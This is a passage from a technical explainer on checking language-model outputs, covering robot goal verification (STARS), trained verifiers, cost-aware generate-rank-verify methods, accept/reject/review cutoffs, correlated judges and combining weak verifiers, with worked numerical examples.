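3. Send each failed goal back to the model with the reason, such as "No. Rack is not grabbable", and search again.
4. Give a language model the remaining goals as a numbered list and ask which is the most reasonable.
5. Ask the user whether that goal is right. After a "no", remove it and repeat step 4. If the user rejects every option, they supply the goal themselves.

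GPT-3 proposed the goals and GPT-4 chose among them. The table shows the percentage of goals the robot achieved with different parts of the system switched on. Without step 4, the robot used the most probable goal.

| Version | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: prompt with examples | 52.5 | 66.7 | 35.7 |
| Beam search | 50.0 | 66.7 | 21.4 |
| Beam search and selection | 40.0 | 66.7 | 21.4 |
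| Beam search, simulation and repair | 77.5 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| All of these (STARS) | 77.5 | 94.4 | 92.9 |
| STARS with the user's answers | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Collecting more candidates didn't help by itself, because over 70% of the kitchen candidates were unusable. When GPT-4 chose among them before the simulation had removed the unusable ones, kitchen completion fell from 50% to 40%. The percentages imply about 40 kitchen goals, so the drop is only four goals in a single run. A goal can sound reasonable but mention a cabinet that the kitchen doesn't have. When GPT-4 chose after the simulation had removed the unusable candidates, its choice raised completion by 17 percentage points for the groceries and 29 for the office.

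It didn't help in the kitchen because GPT-4 had no information about whether a mug was clean or dirty. Adding three sentences of context, including that dishes on the table are dirty and that non-perishable food belongs in the pantry, raised kitchen completion to 92.5% without user review.

The baseline also reached 100% with the user's help, but the user had to say more. In the kitchen, the user needed 403 words with the baseline and 127 with STARS, including 76 words in each case to start the tasks. The word counts imply that the other 51 words with STARS were all one-word answers. With the baseline, the user needed another 327 words because they often had to describe the goal themselves.

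This saving required more computation, with STARS using 3.4 times as many tokens as the baseline in the kitchen and 5.9 times as many in the office. Newer models might propose fewer unusable goals, and a real robot would also drop things. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes the same two safeguards for a robot chef: comparing the model's responses with the robot's stored knowledge, and asking a person to confirm.

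### Cheap checks first

If an answer must pass every check, the order of the checks doesn't affect which answers pass, but it can greatly affect the cost. Suppose a format check costs 1 cent and rejects 20% of answers, a test suite costs 10 cents and rejects 50%, and a person's review costs $2 and rejects 30%. Suppose also that each check rejects the same share of the answers that reach it, regardless of which checks came before.

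| Order | Format | Tests | Person | Total for 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, tests, person | $1.00 | $8.00 | $80.00 | $89.00 |
| Person, tests, format | $0.35 | $7.00 | $200.00 | $207.35 |

The same 28 answers pass either way. The cheapest order is to run the checks from lowest to highest cost divided by the share of answers each rejects. Here the results are 5 cents, 20 cents and $6.67.

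### Training a model to rank candidates

STARS could reject unusable goals because the robot's software knew its own vocabulary and surroundings. Many tasks have no such software, but they do have past questions with known answers. A **trained verifier** is a model trained on labelled right and wrong answers to score new candidates. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, described the basic recipe and introduced the GSM8K problems:

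1. Train a model briefly on about 7,500 problems with worked solutions.
2. Sample 100 new solutions to each problem and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a second model on these labelled solutions to predict the chance that a solution is right.
4. For a new problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one with the highest score.

When GPT-3 models with 6 billion parameters were used both to generate answers and to check them, this method slightly outperformed a single answer from a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems. It didn't help when there were few training problems.

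The labels in step 2 cover only final answers. A process check needs a label for every step of the model's reasoning, and labelling these by hand is slow. According to V and colleagues, many developers instead label a step as correct if a model can still reach the right answer from it within a fixed number of tries. This method can label a wrong step as correct if the model later recovers from it.

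A trained verifier may also rely on superficial features. Cobbe and colleagues suspected this because a small verifier worked well with a large model's solutions. When they sampled more solutions per problem, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and then fell. This is **over-optimisation**, where sampling more solutions to find a high score eventually turns up wrong ones that the verifier mistakenly rates highly. Suppose one solution in 1,000 is wrong but gets a nearly perfect score. A batch of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such solution, and a batch of 3,200 has a 96% chance.

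One remedy is to take a majority vote among the highest-scoring solutions. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

Whether a verifier beats a vote among a model's samples depends on how often the model is right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared the two on problems where 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. When most samples were right, voting chose a right answer 99.1% of the time on Countdown, a number puzzle, and 99.7% on GSM8K. The verifier was barely better on Countdown, at 99.5%, and worse on GSM8K, at 92.7%. When most samples were wrong, the verifier chose a right answer 92.9% of the time on Countdown but only 38.3% on GSM8K.

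### Ranking before a costly check

A trained verifier can also decide which candidates are worth a more expensive check, such as a full set of software tests. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, worked out how to divide spending between generating candidates and checking them. Let g be the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, v the cost of the final check, and h the chance that a candidate with a given score passes. If h is known for every score, the cheapest way to find a passing answer is to check a candidate only when h is above a threshold τ, which satisfies

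v × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × g.

E is the average over all the candidates the model might generate. The expected total cost is v/τ.

Suppose generating a candidate costs $1 and a final check costs $10. One candidate in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of passing, while the rest have a 2% chance. The equation becomes 10 × 0.1 × (0.5 − τ) = τ, so τ is 0.25 and only the high-scoring candidates are worth checking. Finding a passing answer this way costs $40 on average, compared with about $162 if we check every candidate. If the final check cost only $0.10, τ would fall below 0.01 and checking every candidate would be cheapest.

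In practice, nobody knows h for a new question. The researchers' method, ADAP, therefore works in rounds:

1. Generate a small batch of candidates and score them.
2. Rank all the candidates that haven't yet had the final check.
3. Check the highest-scoring ones, up to a limit for the round. Stop as soon as one passes, and return it.
4. If none passes, discard the ones already checked, roughly double the spending limit and start another round.

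The method assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. From this, the researchers proved that its expected cost is at most 154 times the lowest possible. That bound is too loose to be much of a practical guarantee, but the results were better in experiments, which compared the method with generating a fixed number of candidates for every problem and checking a fixed number of them.

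| | Contest mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 27 | 83 |
| Candidates generated by ADAP, on average | 273.5 | 140.4 |
| Final checks by ADAP, on average | 154.6 | 60.7 |
| Success with fixed numbers at the same cost | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| Cost of fixed numbers that always succeed | 2.9 times ADAP's | 5.5 times ADAP's |

ADAP succeeded every time, but the researchers had left out every problem the model never answered correctly, which removed 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. ADAP would never stop on such problems, so it needs a spending limit in real use.

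It also needs a reliable final check, like any system that retries until something passes.

### When to accept, reject or review

Sometimes there is only one candidate, and the choice is whether to accept it, reject it or pay for a review. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, show that with a calibrated score, the best policy has two cutoffs. In a simplified form, let a review cost 1 and always give the right verdict. Let a wrong acceptance cost A and a wrong rejection cost B. If the answer has a chance w of being right, the expected costs are:

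- accept: A(1 − w)
- reject: Bw
- review: 1

Suppose an answer has probability w of being correct, accepting a wrong answer costs as much as A reviews, and rejecting a correct one costs as much as B reviews. Accepting the answer costs less on average than reviewing it when w is above 1 − 1/A, and rejecting it costs less when w is below 1/B. If A is 20 and B is 4, we should accept answers whose probability of being correct is above 95%, reject those below 25% and review the rest. If every answer scored 70%, we would review them all.

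Kiyani and colleagues tested a version that adjusts its cutoffs as results come in. A model filled in small sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. The system solved 44.2% of the puzzles when it ran the resource-intensive check on every digit, which took 5.32 checks per puzzle. With two cutoffs, it solved 43.1% and ran that check 2.87 times per puzzle. With the lightweight score alone, it solved 33.6%. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the lightweight score was less decisive.

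The system also sends a small random share of its confident acceptances and rejections to the costly check. Otherwise, nobody would notice if the answers it accepted started to get worse. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) measured a cost-saving system that kept training on its own verifier's verdicts. The error rate estimated with the verifier stayed at 3% while the true rate reached as much as 32%, a difference that only a separately labelled sample could reveal.

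A cheap check may also suit some questions better than others. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) built a system that learns which of two small verifiers to use. It chose the cheaper verifier 55% of the time on easy mathematics problems and 19% of the time on hard ones. They also ran Kiyani and colleagues' method with each verifier alone. With a target false acceptance rate of at most 20%, that method's actual rates on mathematics were 77% and 58%. The new system's rate was 16%, and it also cost less.

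The new system also used agreement among five sampled answers, so the choice of verifier may explain only part of the improvement. Kiyani and colleagues' guarantee allows for the missed targets, because it lets the error rate exceed the target by a margin that shrinks as results accumulate. Over a few hundred problems, that margin can be large.

### What a second check is worth

The check in the first section accepted 95% of 800 right answers and 30% of 200 wrong ones, letting through 760 right and 60 wrong. Suppose a second check has the same error rates, and we accept only answers that pass both. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it accepts 95% of the 760 and 30% of the 60, leaving 722 right and 18 wrong. If it always repeats the first check's result, the counts stay at 760 and 60. The middle row is for a check that repeats the first result half the time and is independent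 otherwise.

| Second check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Precision if only 200 of 1,000 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 722 | 18 | 97.6% | 71.5% |
| Repeats half the verdicts | 741 | 39 | 95.0% | 54.3% |
| Repeats every verdict | 760 | 60 | 92.7% | 44.2% |

All three second checks have the same error rates when measured alone. To tell them apart, evaluators have to run the first check and each second check on the same labelled answers, then count how many of the first check's false acceptances each second check catches.

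Adding checks can't remove an error that they all share. Suppose 20 of the 200 wrong answers pass every check, and each of the other 180 has a 22% chance of passing any one check. Each check's false acceptance rate is still 30%. Three such checks give a precision of 96.9%, compared with 99.2% if all their errors were independent. With ten checks, precision falls to 96.0%, because the 20 wrong answers still pass while each check rejects another 5% of the remaining right ones.

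*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* describes this kind of blind spot, which is another reason to measure how well checks catch mistakes made by the model that will write the answers.

Language models on a panel make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used the reasoning described in the section on voting to calculate that nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391 were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

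An average correlation can hide the value of adding a judge to the panel. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that one more vote matters only where it can change the result, so its value may lie in a small group of closely divided cases. It makes sense to measure a new judge on those cases.

A costly check that can overrule the whole panel may be more useful elsewhere. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) simulated a panel of workers voting on each case. Each worker usually had a 20% error rate, but in 10% of cases something misled them all. A check with a 2% error rate then reviewed about a quarter of the cases.

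| Wrong in misleading cases | No check | Closest votes checked | Random cases checked | Cases with the largest expected gain checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of workers | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% of workers | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

The last four columns show the final error rates. In the second row, 24% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, so checking only close votes was worse than checking cases at random, and the best policy was to check the unanimous ones first. If the check was also always wrong in the misleading cases, checking everything gave an 11.80% error rate in the first setting, slightly worse than checking nothing.

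### Combining many weak checks

When checks are weak, accepting only answers that pass all of them discards many right ones. A weighted combination of their results can do better. If a check accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the checks' errors are independent, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, and its rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f).

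Suppose an answer starts with an 80% chance of being right. The check from the previous example rejects it, which multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.70, or about 0.07. Three much weaker checks, which each accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, all accept it, and each acceptance multiplies the odds by 1.2. A simple vote accepts the answer by three to one, although the answer has only about a 33% chance of being right.

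Setting these weights normally takes many labelled answers. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimated them mostly from how often the checks agree. Their method, Weaver, converts each check's score to "accept" or "reject", drops the least useful checks and assumes that the rest make independent errors. Under that assumption, two checks' verdicts vary together only because both respond to whether the answer is right. Their covariance is

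π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂,

where π is the share of answers that are right and each J is a check's Youden's J (t − f). With three checks there are three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown values of J. The researchers estimated π from a labelled set of 1% of the questions.

The researchers generated 100 answers per question with Llama 3.3 70B and had up to 33 models score them. Some of these scorers were language models prompted as judges, and others were reward models, which developers train to score answers. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

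| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

The plain average did worse than the top-ranked reward model alone, so adding checks without weighting them can make results worse. Some of Weaver's gain may depend on information that a user would need labels to get, because the researchers also tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, grouped by the share of answers that were right.

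The independence assumption is also a weakness. If two checks both favour long answers, they will tend to agree for that reason, and the method may treat this agreement as evidence of accuracy and give both checks too much weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional check helped less, which they attribute to correlated biases on hard examples. Testing the final combination still requires a labelled sample.

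Running dozens of models on every answer takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. The smaller model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by at least 97%. They trained and tested it on questions from the same sets, so it may do less well on new kinds of questions.

### Choosing checks for a task

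These results suggest a procedure for choosing checks:

1. List the ways the answer could be wrong, and find the best evidence for each: running it, testing it against formal rules, looking it up or asking the user.
2. Identify any action that can't be undone, and put a check before it.
3. Estimate what a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection cost, compared with one review, and calculate the two cutoffs.
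4. Test the checks together on a labelled sample. Keep a check only if it catches errors that the others miss.
5. Run the automatic checks in order of cost per rejection, and review the answers that fall between the cutoffs.
6. Review a random sample of accepted answers, including ones on which every check agreed.

The costs below are made up and use the cost of one review as the unit. Reviewing the factual answer means looking it up, and reviewing the household plan means asking the user.

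| Task | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection | Reject below | Accept without review above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to code that issues refunds | 50 | 2 | 50% | 98% |
| Opening year of a bridge, for a quiz | 4 | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| Where a robot should put an object | 5 | 2 | 50% | 80% |

For **a code change**, the first checks are the existing tests, run in a clean copy of the system, and a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Code that issues refunds also needs tests with hostile inputs. In the studies of passing patches described earlier, between 8% and 33% failed a further check, so passing the tests is unlikely to justify 98% confidence. A person therefore needs to review every refund change that passes, and check especially whether the tests match the request in the bug report. For an internal script where a mistake is only five times as bad as having to do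 a review, the upper cutoff is 80%, and a good set of tests may be enough.

For a factual answer, asking the model the same question a few times is a quick first check. If the answers disagree, someone should look up the correct one. If they agree, the model may still be repeating a mistake, so the decision to accept the answer should depend on how often such answers were right in a labelled sample. The accuracy of automatic lookup needs measuring too. In Han and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o with access to a search engine judged answers correctly 84% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions but only 61% of the time on another. On the second set, 56% of the answers it accepted were right.

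If the question is about a drug dose, a mistake might be 1,000 times as bad as having to do a lookup, which puts the upper cutoff at 99.9%. Showing that a check is that reliable would take about 3,000 labelled answers that the check accepted, with no errors among them, so it is easier to look up every dose.

For a household plan, the robot's software should first remove goals the robot can't carry out, since this takes none of the user's time. A language model can then choose among the rest, but only the user knows where things belong. Without the user, STARS achieved 77.5% of the kitchen goals, which is below the 80% cutoff, so the robot should ask about those. It achieved 94.4% of the grocery goals, so the robot could act on those without asking and let the user correct the occasional mistake.

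The office figure was 92.9%, but some objects there go in the trash, and the user may not be able to get them back. The robot should ask before throwing anything away. It will also need to ask less over time if it remembers the answers. After the user had confirmed each goal once, STARS repeated all three tasks without making a mistake, asking another question or calling the language model again.
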